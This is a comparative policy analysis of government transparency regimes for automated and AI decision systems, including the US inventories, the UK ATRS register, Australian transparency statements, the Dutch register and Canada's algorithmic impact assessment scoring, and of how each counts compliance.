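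The checking was still one-sided. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), officials interviewed agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Six more agencies had initially reported one, but all six withdrew their entries after deciding that the systems did not meet the definition. The department explained how to amend the survey but left the decision to each agency. Agencies that answered "no" could add a system later, but they faced no comparable interview. A process like this can remove systems that agencies listed by mistake, but it will seldom find ones they left out.

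The follow-up questions may also have narrowed the test. One was whether staff used a system's output for immediate decisions or as part of "a more comprehensive review process". This distinction resembles the federal test, although California's law also covers systems that only assist a decision.

### New York's argument over spreadsheets

New York City tried to have a task force settle the definition. It was the first US jurisdiction to set up a task force on government use of automated decision systems, according to *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a critical report on the process by the AI Now Institute and community groups. The mayor appointed city officials and outside experts in 2018 and gave them 18 months. A year later, members were still unsure how to define the systems they were supposed to examine, the Brooklyn Eagle (2019) reported.

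New York City's task force was split over how broadly to define the systems it covered. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes an outside member who wrote that the non-governmental members had "repeatedly argued" for a broad definition, under which a system's purpose would help decide whether it counted. Spreadsheets could then qualify. The member denied that this breadth had delayed the group. Outside organisations had agreed on a definition by August 2018, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), a privacy group. Agreement was probably easier for them because they would not have had to catalogue the spreadsheets.

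Both sides had a point. New Zealand's reason for leaving "algorithm" undefined applies to spreadsheets too, but a city has a huge number of harmless ones. A definition based on technology will miss the few dangerous ones, while a definition that includes every spreadsheet would make those hard to find among the rest.

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) noted that its final report was advisory, and no agency had to comply. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020), which had joined the critics' report, complained in testimony to the city council that the task force's report offered little information on the systems the city actually used. AI Now had meanwhile published its own list of systems. A provisional list might have helped the task force's members too, because it is easier to argue about whether a particular tool should count than about an abstract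 definition.

### The case for a narrow scope

Officials who prefer a narrow scope can argue that it concentrates effort on the systems that matter. OMB wrote in 2025 that it wanted the "minimum number of requirements necessary" for trustworthy use. An impact assessment takes staff time, and an agency that must assess its meeting scheduler as thoroughly as its fraud detector will probably assess both badly. Some evidence supports this argument. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the required information on risk. Agencies that cannot complete the paperwork for a few hundred uses would probably not complete it for thousands.

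This is a good argument for giving low-risk systems lighter duties, but it works only if agencies put the right systems in the narrow high-impact category. The principal basis test may exclude some important ones. Many federal tools only select which cases staff will examine closely. The Social Security Administration, for example, uses models to flag disability claims that are likely to contain errors. A person makes every final decision, but the models affect who gets a second look. Das and colleagues found that agencies left just over half of such triage tools out of the high-impact category.

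Even when duties apply only to a narrow set of systems, agencies can still disclose information about the rest. Das and colleagues recommend that whenever a use moves into or out of the covered category, the agency should publish the old and new categories, the office responsible, the evidence, and whether the system, the criteria or only the record changed. Doing this for the 44 uses that lost their label would have taken a few hours. It would not catch systems that an agency never flagged, as in California's first inventory. To find those, someone outside the agency would need to examine the systems behind a sample of the "no" answers.

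## Publishing registers and inventories

Once an agency decides that a system is covered, it has to publish a description of it. The UK and the Netherlands publish a record for each system, and US agencies list theirs in an inventory. Canada publishes the results of an impact assessment. Australia instead requires each agency to publish a single statement of a few hundred words covering all its use of AI.

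A publication rate means different things depending on whether it counts tools or agencies. If a British department fails to publish a record, the public misses one tool, but if an Australian agency fails to publish its statement, the public may learn nothing about any of its AI. An Australian agency that does publish has a rate of 100%, even if its statement doesn't describe any specific system.

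### What a British record contains

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template, and a record is a completed copy of it. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes two tiers in the template: a plain-language summary for the public and a longer section for experts. In the longer section, officials explain who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into a decision, how people can appeal, what data and models it uses, and what risks the team has considered. Some questions are very specific, such as what each dataset was used for during development.

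A record reaches the public in five steps:

1. The organisation maps its algorithmic tools and picks out those in scope.
2. The team responsible for each tool fills in the template, with help from the supplier if it bought the tool.
3. Officials remove or blur anything too sensitive to release.
4. The central team at the Government Digital Service, which runs the standard, publishes the record on the government's website.
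5. If the organisation later retires the tool, the team updates the record to show this.

For the third step, the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets a useful test. Officials should imagine that a member of the public has requested a complete internal record of the tool under freedom of information law, and publish whatever they would have released. They should publish nothing only if they would have refused even to confirm that the tool existed, which, according to the policy, should be rare. Suppliers can't expect much secrecy, since the policy warns that broad use of the commercial exemption would defeat its purpose.

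The usual advice is to describe sensitive details more broadly, for example by naming a type of data instead of the source. Officials can also mark a field as exempt and give the reason. Unlike a broad description, an exemption shows readers that information was withheld.

### The UK count from 2021 to 2026

The government published the standard in November 2021 and piloted it with volunteers in the first half of 2022. The first six records came from those pilots, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. By March 2024 there were seven records.

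The register held only seven records, a poor result for more than two years of a voluntary scheme. A survey by the National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, helps explain why. Of 32 public bodies that had deployed AI, 8 said they always or usually complied with the standard. Even that number looks high, given that some of the seven records came from police forces. A body with no tools in scope could truthfully say that it complied, but some answers may also have been optimistic.

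In February 2024 the government declared the standard mandatory for departments, but it did not publish the policy defining which organisations and tools were covered until 17 December, more than ten months later. In May, a minister told Parliament that officials were already helping the 16 largest ministerial departments and the tax authority to map their tools and draft their first records, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a copy of the exchange.

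| Date | Records on the UK register |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| Early May 2025 | 59 |
| April 2026 | 125 |
| August 2026 | 136 |

The Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, criticised the January 2025 figure. Its March 2025 report on AI in government warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. Publication had already sped up by then. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that 53 of the 59 records in early May had appeared in the previous twelve months. The MPs probably added pressure, but much of the increase came from mapping that began before their report.

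The total includes records from organisations that had no duty to publish, so it does not measure how well departments are complying. In the months before May 2025, the Government Digital Service published 26 records from central departments and their attached bodies and 10 from councils and devolved administrations. In June 2026 the register's search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, listed 37 organisations, 15 of which were councils, police forces, Welsh bodies and other local or regional organisations. Some public bodies will evidently publish without being ordered to, but they are a small group, given that the UK has hundreds of councils.

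Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* gives the most recent count. It covered every record and found 136 from 73 bodies. That is more bodies than the search page lists, perhaps because it counted attached bodies separately from their parent departments. No body had more than six records. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, was one of two with six. Six tools seems low for an organisation of that size, but no published figure shows what the right number would be.

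### How the UK enforces the mandate

Since a missing record brings no penalty, the government relies on its control over spending to get records published. Ian Murray, a minister in the technology department, told Parliament in February 2026 that a team seeking funds for an in-scope tool must commit to publishing a record before it receives them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

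The guidance for applicants is less strict. Under *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), only teams whose spending request is rated high for risk and importance, or has a rating that calls for central control, must explain how they are meeting the commitment. They can show a plan to publish instead of a record. If they answer "no", they must give a reason, but that answer "will not lead to an automatic rejection".

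This is still more than New Zealand's charter has, because an official must answer a direct question when the organisation wants approval. It works best for large new purchases. A tool that has run for ten years may never come up for approval, and neither may one that staff build within an existing budget. These are also the tools that a department is most likely to overlook when it maps its systems. And since the team only has to commit to publishing, somebody must check afterwards that it did.

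### Did UK departments publish everything?

The government's 2025 promise to publish records covered only the in-scope tools that departments had identified by March, which left out several kinds of tool. The records therefore do not support Government Digital Service's claim that publishing them "gives us a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms.

One gap was arm's-length bodies, public organisations that work at some distance from ministers. Many are subject to the mandate, and the scope policy names HM Land Registry and the prison and probation service as examples. This is a large omission because decisions about prisoners are among the most serious a government makes. The Government Digital Service started its campaign to help public bodies map their tools in July 2025, four months after the cut-off date.

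The promise also did not cover tools that departments adopted or discovered after March 2025. There were probably quite a few in the following nine months, when ministers were pushing departments to use more AI.

The government could not easily have checked whether departments had found everything. In February 2026, Murray acknowledged in an answer to Parliament that no single mandated mechanism counts every AI tool departments use. According to Parallel Parliament, an MP had asked him eleven days earlier whether his department kept or planned a register of AI systems across government, and he had pointed to the standard. But the standard covers only tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect or deal directly with the public, and it exempts tools that have not yet reached a pilot.

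In June 2026, the list of organisations on the register's search page included 16 of the 17 in the first phase of the mandate. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport was missing. It may have no tools in scope, which would be consistent with the promise, but the public cannot tell whether that is the reason or the department has not looked hard enough. The department could resolve this by publishing a short note stating that it had searched and found none.

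The denominator is unclear because neither the OECD nor the Government Digital Service gives the number of tools that departments had identified by March 2025. With that number, readers could at least compare the tools identified with the records and with later discoveries.

The UK scope rule covers a tool that "meaningfully assists" a decision, even if it only scores or sorts cases, so it includes many triage tools that the US principal basis test can exclude.

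### Missing inventories and published plans in the United States

Executive Order 13960 told US agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. Two years later, about half or more of the agencies that should have published one had not, according to *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, a December 2022 study by Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford University. The researchers also looked for public evidence that the government had met 45 requirements from two executive orders and a 2020 law, and could confirm this for fewer than 40% of them.

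A search like this can only find what agencies make public. Officials may have met some of the other requirements without announcing it, so the true rate of implementation was probably higher than 40%. This caveat does not apply to the inventories, because the requirement was to publish them.

A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the inventories themselves and found that only 5 of 20 were complete. The others contained errors or lacked required details, such as how far along a project was. The auditors checked the information agencies had reported about their uses, so even the five complete inventories could have been missing systems.

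Publication later improved sharply, at least for AI plans. A 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, also at Stanford, found that 86% of agencies had published plans for complying with the White House's March 2024 memorandum on AI, compared with 12% that had published an earlier AI plan due in 2021.

The earlier plan concerned agencies' powers to regulate AI in the private sector, on which many had little to say. The 2024 plan concerned agencies' own use of AI, and an agency that used none could comply by posting a statement saying so. For the 2024 plan, the White House also set a 180-day deadline, promised a template and required each agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer, so there was a specific official to follow up with. Interest in AI had also grown sharply after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which would have made even the same request harder to ignore.

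The changes were all introduced together, so their individual effects can't be separated. The deadline and the named official seem the most likely to transfer to other governments. The comparison does show that agencies that ignored one instruction could follow another.

But a compliance plan is easy to publish because it describes what an agency intends to do. A competent official can write one without visiting the teams that run the systems. To compile an inventory, someone has to find those teams. The rise from 12% to 86% is good evidence that agencies had begun to take the White House's paperwork requirements seriously, but weak evidence that they had found all their AI or were managing it better.

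### Australia's disputed denominator

Australia's AI policy, which took effect in September 2024, required most federal government bodies to appoint an official accountable for AI and to publish a transparency statement on their website by 28 February 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which runs the policy, wrote a standard for what the statements should contain.

Only 55 bodies met the deadline, according to Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test*, a little under 60% of the 94 that the government now considers bound. More published later. Two groups of researchers then tried to work out the publication rate independently and got very different answers.

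Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, began their search in August 2025 and found no public list of the statements or of the bodies required to publish them. They searched the web as an interested citizen might, then went through the websites of individual bodies, and collected 110 statements, including some from bodies that had published voluntarily. In November the DTA sent them a list of 92 bodies that it considered bound by the policy, and the researchers understood that the DTA regarded all 92 as compliant.

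The list was originally a list of bodies that had published statements, which partly explains the perfect score. Five of the bodies belonged to Parliament, which the researchers thought the policy did not cover. The researchers could find no website or statement for another, the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which had ceased operations in 2014.

Another 23 bodies had statements but were not on the list, and the researchers found it hard to see why most of them would not be bound. They also identified 30 bodies that might be bound but for which they could find no statement. The DTA considers these 30 out of scope, according to *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), a summary by ADM+S, the research centre that published the study.

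In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) started from a government directory instead. They excluded defence and intelligence bodies and one that had been restructured, which left 173. In November 2025 they found AI transparency statements for 101 of these.

| Count | Bodies expected to publish | Bodies that had published | Rate |
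|---|---|---|---|
| DTA, November 2025 | 92 | 92 | 100% |
| The same list plus the 30 disputed bodies | 122 | 92 | 75% |
| Pan and colleagues, November 2025 | 173 | 101 | 58% |
| DTA, March 2026 | 94 | 94 | 100% |

Almost all of the difference comes from the denominator. The policy binds "non-corporate" Commonwealth entities, which are legally part of the Commonwealth itself, and only encourages corporate ones to follow it. Some of the 30 disputed bodies, such as the Reserve Bank and the National Disability Insurance Agency, are corporate, so the DTA has a good argument for leaving those out. Pan and colleagues' 173 must include many more corporate bodies, so 58% understates compliance.

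It may be a better measure of what the public can find out. A disabled person whose support depends on the National Disability Insurance Agency is unlikely to care about the agency's legal form. The agency spends tens of billions of dollars a year through decisions about individuals, yet Weatherall and colleagues could find no statement from it. The National Capital Authority, which looks after parts of Canberra, had to publish one. The Australian rule covers bodies according to their legal form, which has little to do with the harm their algorithms could cause.

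The researchers were right about some of the other agencies. By March 2026 the DTA's list of mandatory statements included the Australian Skills Quality Authority, one of the 23 agencies the DTA had previously left out, and the Net Zero Economy Authority, apparently one of the 30 for which the researchers had found no statement. The list no longer included the defunct health agency. The government's rate was 100% both before and after these corrections, so it was not much use for detecting the errors.

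### What the Australian statements tell readers

The standard requires each body to give its reasons for using AI, classify its uses, and describe how it monitors them and protects the public. A member of Weatherall's team read all 110 statements and coded a few basic points:

| Finding | Statements (of 110) |
|---|---|
| Body says it uses no AI | 14 |
| Reader cannot tell whether the body uses AI | 5 |
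| No mention of having appointed an accountable official | 11 |
| Official appointed, but no further information | 7 |
| Nothing on human oversight | 14 |
| Oversight wording copied or paraphrased from the standard | 19 |

Some of these bodies were not using AI and so had less to explain. Of the 14 that did not mention human oversight, 7 were using AI, as were 8 of the 11 that did not mention an accountable official. These omissions breach the standard, but they occur in a minority of statements. More often, a statement complies without being informative.

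The Treasury wrote that it does not use AI in ways that the public may interact with directly, or be significantly affected by, without human intervention. This could mean that the public never encounters its AI, that the effects are small, or that the effects are large but a person checks the results. Weatherall and colleagues blame the standard, which combines all three questions in a single requirement that the Treasury repeated. The Australian Federal Police wrote that it was "exploring opportunities to enrich data", which might mean cleaning up an audio recording or predicting who will commit a crime.

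A few statements were much better. IP Australia, the intellectual property office, described a fully automated tool that checks trade marks and interacts directly with the public. The researchers found specific examples like this the most useful part of any statement, but the standard does not ask for them.

Pan and colleagues found that the median statement was 498 words long, about a ninth of the length of a typical app's privacy policy, but just as hard to read. Every statement mentioned compliance with rules, on average in eight passages. About 74% discussed the effect on the public, and only 41% defined AI. This suggests that officials wrote mainly for the people who would check their compliance with the policy. The short statements do not prove that officials were hiding anything, since a body whose only AI tool is an office assistant has little to report.

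The missing definitions matter most for older systems. The tax office says it does not count rules-based analytics as AI, which matches the government's definition. A new version of Robodebt would therefore probably fall outside the requirement, as it would under the US definition. At least one body has chosen to go further. Services Australia, which pays benefits, titled its statement *Automation and artificial intelligence transparency statement*. A privacy law that takes effect on 10 December 2026 will also require many agencies to publish information about automated decisions, which may cover some of the systems the AI policy omits.

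### Repairs to the Australian scheme

Weatherall and colleagues recommended in February 2026 that the government put links to all the statements in one place, and within two months it had done so. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced that all 94 bodies subject to the standard had published statements, along with 20 volunteers. The agency did not say whether the study had prompted the new list, but the list was an easy and obvious improvement, and anyone can now check a body's name against it.

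The quality of the statements is harder to fix. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) said it was briefing officials on how to improve them and considering how to make sure agencies keep them up to date. But its list, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, carries a notice that agencies are responsible for accuracy and that the DTA "does not validate or endorse individual statements". The policy also sets no consequence for publishing a bad statement or failing to publish one.

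The official list also keeps no history, so an agency can delete an awkward sentence without leaving a trace there. Ben Swift of the Australian National University has used an automated tracker to save a copy of every statement each day since November 2025, according to ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker*. By June 2026 it had recorded 436 changes across 112 statements, and only three of the bodies it followed had neither published a statement nor qualified for an exemption, according to ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*. Some of the changes may be artefacts of website redesigns.

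The tracker's comparison of wording across agencies showed no text unique to the health department's statement, though this may be because smaller health bodies reused it. Many of these bodies use the department's computer systems and have the same AI tools, so identical wording can be accurate, but users can't learn from it what a particular body does with those tools.

Under a new version of the policy, in force since December 2025, agencies must keep a register of their higher-risk AI uses and assess the impact of each one. They do not have to publish the register or the assessments. Australia will soon have records of individual systems much like those in the UK, but only officials will be able to read them.

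### A Dutch count from outside the register

The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, but no statute required public bodies to use it. The government asked them to start with the algorithms that affect people most. Amsterdam's 41 records there suggest that some bodies took the register seriously.

In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit estimated how much was missing from the register by asking 70 central government organisations which AI systems they had. They reported 433, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the register.

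The 5% figure probably makes the register look worse than it was. Many of the 433 systems were experiments or internal tools, and the register also covers simpler algorithms that the auditor did not count as AI. A rate for systems that affect individuals would be more informative and might be several times higher. But the organisations readily named hundreds of systems when an auditor asked, which suggests that most of the unregistered systems were left out because nobody had made publication a priority.

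## Assessing impact before a system is used: Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply, requires a department to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before a system goes live. The official responsible is normally an assistant deputy minister. Unlike a British transparency record, which can be accurate without changing anything, the assessment produces a score that determines which safeguards the department must apply. If the score is high enough, a person must make the final decision.

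### Which systems need an assessment

A system needs an assessment only if it meets all five conditions in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

1. A federal department uses it. About 97 institutions count as departments.
2. The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
3. It plays a part in an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests.
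4. It replaces or assists human judgement.
5. It is in production. A pilot counts if its outputs affect real clients.

This scope is much wider than that of the US principal basis test. It includes tools that only show an officer a score or summary, even if the officer makes the final decision, and tools that sort applications by complexity. A system can qualify whatever technique it uses, including handwritten rules.

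Robodebt would have been hard to classify under the guide, which excludes systems that automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria set in law. The scheme's income averaging was a calculation, but the scheme was unlawful, and the averaging arguably replaced a judgement about what people had earned. A careful lawyer would probably have put it in scope, but a busy project team might not have consulted one.

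The largest gap in the directive's coverage is the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and is excluded by its own statute. The directive covers the defence department but not the armed forces. It also does not cover national security systems, though the government encourages their users to comply as far as they safely can.

Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless they change substantially. The government traces its use of AI back to 1994, so there may be quite a few of these systems. An old system comes into scope if a department upgrades its analysis, applies it to a different group of people or uses it for another service. Routine maintenance and security patches don't affect the exemption. The exemption avoids a lot of retrospective paperwork, but it also gives departments a small reason to leave ageing systems unchanged.

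### From answers to a score

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a team should complete the questionnaire once at the start of design, when the answers can still shape the system, and again before launch, to check that they describe what the team built. The department publishes the second version in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the government's public data site. Publishing only this version is a missed opportunity, because readers with both could see what the department changed in between.

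The current questionnaire, dated May 2026, has 65 questions that add to the risk score:

| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, need for new legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs or keeps learning |
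| Decision | 1 | 8 | Type of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing about the risks. Four concern consultation, and the other 37 concern data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

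The two totals combine as follows:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the final score is the raw risk score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% or more, the final score is the raw risk score minus 15%.

The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I is 0% to 25%, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75%, and Level IV is 76% to 100%.

Under these weights, data can add more points than impact on people. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and type of decision, and no points for anything else, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is only Level II. This case is unlikely, because a system with such severe effects would nearly always use personal data and score points elsewhere, but it shows that the level measures the whole project and not only the harm it could do.

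The rule for unknown answers is more worrying. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells teams that do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the team gets no credit, but on risk questions a team can lower its score by not knowing something. The second assessment should correct this if the team has learned the answer by then.

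### An invented grant system

Suppose a department gives grants for home repairs and wants a model to approve simple applications by itself, leaving the rest to officers. The team's answers produce these scores:

| Area | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 8 | 15 |
| Decision | 5 | 8 |
| Impact | 27 | 52 |
| Data | 29 | 55 |
| Raw risk score | 90 | 169 |
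| Mitigation | 58 | 77 |

The mitigation score is 75% of its maximum, which is too low to reduce the impact score. The final score is 90, or 53% of the maximum of 169, which puts the system at Level III. At that level a human must make the final decision, so the model cannot approve anything by itself and the project loses most of its purpose.

Before the second assessment, the team consults a group representing disabled homeowners and adds an audit trail. The mitigation score rises by 5 points to 63, or 82%. None of the answers about risk have changed, but the final score is now 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45%. The system drops to Level II, and the model is now allowed to approve applications.

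Both improvements may be worthwhile, and the reduction is meant to reward them. But the rule gives no credit for raising mitigation from 20% to 79%, then a large reward for the next point. That reward can move any raw score between about 86 and 99 from Level III to Level II. A team just above the Level III threshold therefore has a strong reason to look for a few more mitigation points, though a consultation and an audit trail are not obvious substitutes for a human decision.

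Many real systems score far from a threshold. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine learning tool used in employment insurance give it a raw score of 30 and put it at Level I, the lowest level. That seems reasonable, since the tool is meant to find cases where recalculating a claim would not change anything.

### What each level requires

These were the main requirements in the directive's 2023 text:

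| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Explanation | General, published | Given to each client refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | Made by a human | Made by a human |
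| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with checks that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

A Level IV system needs political approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. From Level II upwards, a department must also get an expert review and publish it in full or in summary. At Level IV, the review needs at least two experts. The department chooses the reviewers, who can be academics, officials from other public bodies or contractors it pays. Instead of getting a review, it can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

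Some duties apply at every level, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. Departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, develop ways to test for bias before launch, monitor outcomes and tell clients how to challenge a decision. They must also publish information on whether the system is effective, which registers in other countries rarely include.

The requirements rise most between Level II and Level III, where decisions can no longer be automated and the head of the department must sign. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, the heaviest user of the process, had published seven assessments by late 2023, all rated Level II, according to *CIMM* (2023), its reply to a question in Parliament. The systems included triage of visitor visa applications from overseas and analysis of applications from the spouses of people in Canada.

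Level II is meant for moderate effects that are probably reversible and short-term. A couple whose spousal application is refused might not see the effects that way. But a tool that can only speed up approvals does less harm than one that can refuse people, and at least one of the seven, judging by its name, made only positive findings on eligibility. Seven identical results could mean that similar tools deserve similar scores, or that teams know the threshold for a higher level and stay below it, and the levels alone can't show which. The published results do explain why a system received its level, so outsiders can examine the reasoning. US agencies often failed to give such an explanation when they moved a use out of the high-impact category.

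### Lawyers and subject specialists

The score depends on the quality of the answers, and officials think those improved when a wider range of people contributed. A department's IT staff often ran the early assessments. Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, who work on the tool at the Treasury Board Secretariat, discussed this for the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Deshaies suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped to judge a system's effects on people. Hall said that a broader mix of staff had helped to improve the immigration department's assessments.

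This is plausible because 20 of the 65 risk questions concern impact, and a software engineer has no special knowledge of whether a refusal can be reversed. But the two officials run the process they were describing and offered no measure of quality. A researcher could test the claim fairly cheaply by having lawyers score early and late assessments without seeing the dates.

The current guidance tells teams to involve legal services, privacy officials and diversity specialists. Involving them makes a good assessment slower and more expensive, which may explain some of the reluctance to start one.

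### How many assessments departments have published

Departments were slow to begin doing assessments. *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an early article in the trade publication Research Money, cited a Globe and Mail report that only one assessment existed, from the Treasury Board itself. The newspaper had also found a case in which the defence department failed to do one.

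Five assessments had been published by the directive's third review, apparently written in 2022. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies attributed the low number to the pandemic, which had diverted staff, and to the exemption for older systems. They also thought some institutions might not know about the directive. The effects of the pandemic and the exemption should have faded with time, and publication did speed up. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 assessments in August 2024.

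The Open Government Portal and the immigration department's reply to Parliament provide dates for at least 19 assessments:

| Year | Immigration department | Other departments |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 1 (Public Health Agency) |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 (Veterans Affairs) |
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1 | 3 (Treasury Board Secretariat, Public Services and Procurement, Border Services Agency) |
| 2025 | 2 | 2 (both Employment and Social Development) |
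| 2026, to March | 0 | 1 (federal pay administration) |
| Total | 11 | 8 |

This count of 19 omits at least nine assessments, because only 13 of the 19 had appeared by August 2024, when the full total was already 22. The other six came later, the newest for a virtual assistant that helps with pay cases, according to the Government of Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026). If no department has withdrawn an assessment, the total was at least 28 by the end of March 2026.

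The immigration department accounts for 11 of the 19 assessments. The World Privacy Forum's 2024 figure of nearly half is a better estimate of its share, because the department's reply to Parliament makes its assessments easier to date, so they are overrepresented among the 19. A large share is natural, since the department makes a huge number of decisions about individuals. Still, the 19 come from only seven or eight of the roughly 97 institutions that the directive covers. Many of the others may have no system in scope but, as in the UK, the public cannot tell.

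### The AI Register of 2025

In November 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a register, which listed 409 systems from 42 institutions. Dividing 28 assessments by 409 systems gives 7%, but this is not a publication rate.

Most of the 409 systems probably don't need a published assessment. About 44% were still in development, and only 39%, or roughly 160, were in production. Many of those translate, transcribe or search documents and make no decisions about people. Some are older than the April 2020 cut-off, and some belong to exempt bodies such as the tax agency.

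The two lists also differ in scope, because the register covers AI while the directive covers any automated system that assists a decision. Three of the immigration department's seven assessments were for systems that the department said did not use AI. Even a complete AI register would therefore not give the denominator for a compliance rate, which is the number of systems that meet all five conditions. Only the departments could work out that number.

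Another count, by a research centre at Western University in Ontario, found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. The 303 probably include tools the directive doesn't cover, so the figure reflects how few assessments the public can find more than how many tools breach the directive.

### What the register leaves out

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), the first detailed study of the register, cited that count. The University of Toronto researchers used the English version of all 409 entries to count systems by user, status, supplier and use of personal information. One of them then coded the descriptions using a framework for studying how algorithms interact with office procedures and staff discretion, and all four discussed the codes. They did not measure agreement between coders, and they studied only the entries, not the systems. The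 counts are solid, but the claims about emphasis in the entries depend more on the researchers' reading.

They found that government employees were the intended users of 86% of the systems, but systems used by employees can still affect the public. Border agency officials, for example, use the Fuzzy Search tool to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The entry gives almost no detail on how officers review the matches or how much weight they give them. A tool like this easily meets the third and fourth conditions of the directive.

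Other entries have similar gaps:

- Nearly a quarter do not specify their data.
- Few explain how the department trains staff to interpret the outputs or notice errors.
- Many describe tasks in which mistakes are inevitable, such as classification, without mentioning that the system can be wrong.
- Few show a completed impact assessment.

Chinook, a tool that the immigration department has used in processing visas and permits, does not appear in the register under that name. Das and colleagues say it may be listed under another description, but an applicant who had read about Chinook in the news could not find it by searching for its name.

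The researchers conclude that the register risks offering "visibility without contestability", where people can see that a system exists but can't challenge what it does. I think this is partly because of how the government made the register. According to the OECD, officials assembled this early version from existing material, including published assessments, answers to Parliament and information requests. This method is quick, but the resulting list will mostly repeat what has already been disclosed.

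In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the Government of Canada promised a register with information on how developers trained each model, quality assurance, bias and measures of success. The first version has fields for a system's purpose, data sources, status and supplier, but none for bias or quality assurance. Officials consulted the public from January to March 2026 and planned to report on the responses that autumn. The government could easily improve the register by linking each entry to the system's impact assessment, or by adding a sentence explaining why the system does not need one. Readers could then see which departments had considered whether an assessment was needed.

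### Publishing before launch

An assessment published after a system launches can still inform the public, but it is too late to shape the design. The directive was unclear on timing for its first four years, and Bitar and colleagues found that departments relied mostly on ad hoc guidance. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) clarified the timing by requiring departments to publish assessments before launch.

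It is hard to check whether departments comply, because a record on the portal gives the date of release but not the date the system came into use. The AI Register gives each system's status and a date, so a researcher could match the two sources for systems that appear in both.

The directive also requires departments to review assessments on a schedule and after changes to a system. The portal shows when a department last modified a record, but that date is poor evidence of a review. At least five records, including those of Veterans Affairs and the Treasury Board Secretariat, were last modified between 20 and 22 November 2024, which looks like a bulk update to the website. More recent changes, such as the border agency's in February 2026, may reflect real revisions.

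### What the reviews changed

The government originally had to review the directive every six months. The first review clarified the text, and the second led to guidance. The third, completed in 2023, made the most important changes. Besides fixing the timing, it required departments to publish their expert reviews, strengthened the rules on bias and reduced reviews of the directive to once every two years.

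It also extended the directive to internal services such as hiring and pay, after revelations that government bodies were using AI to recruit staff. In February 2024 the Treasury Board Secretariat published an assessment of a hiring pilot, and in April the procurement department published one for an AI assistant for pay cases. None of the earlier dated assessments in the portal concerned a service for government staff. I think this is the clearest sign in the Canadian record that a rule change altered what departments did, although the change was in their paperwork.

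The timing also suggests that a deadline prompted some departments to publish. Departments had until 25 April 2024 to bring existing systems into line with the new requirements. Three assessments came out in the two months up to that date, including one from the immigration department on the day itself. With numbers this small, it could be a coincidence, but the British records also arrived just before a deadline.

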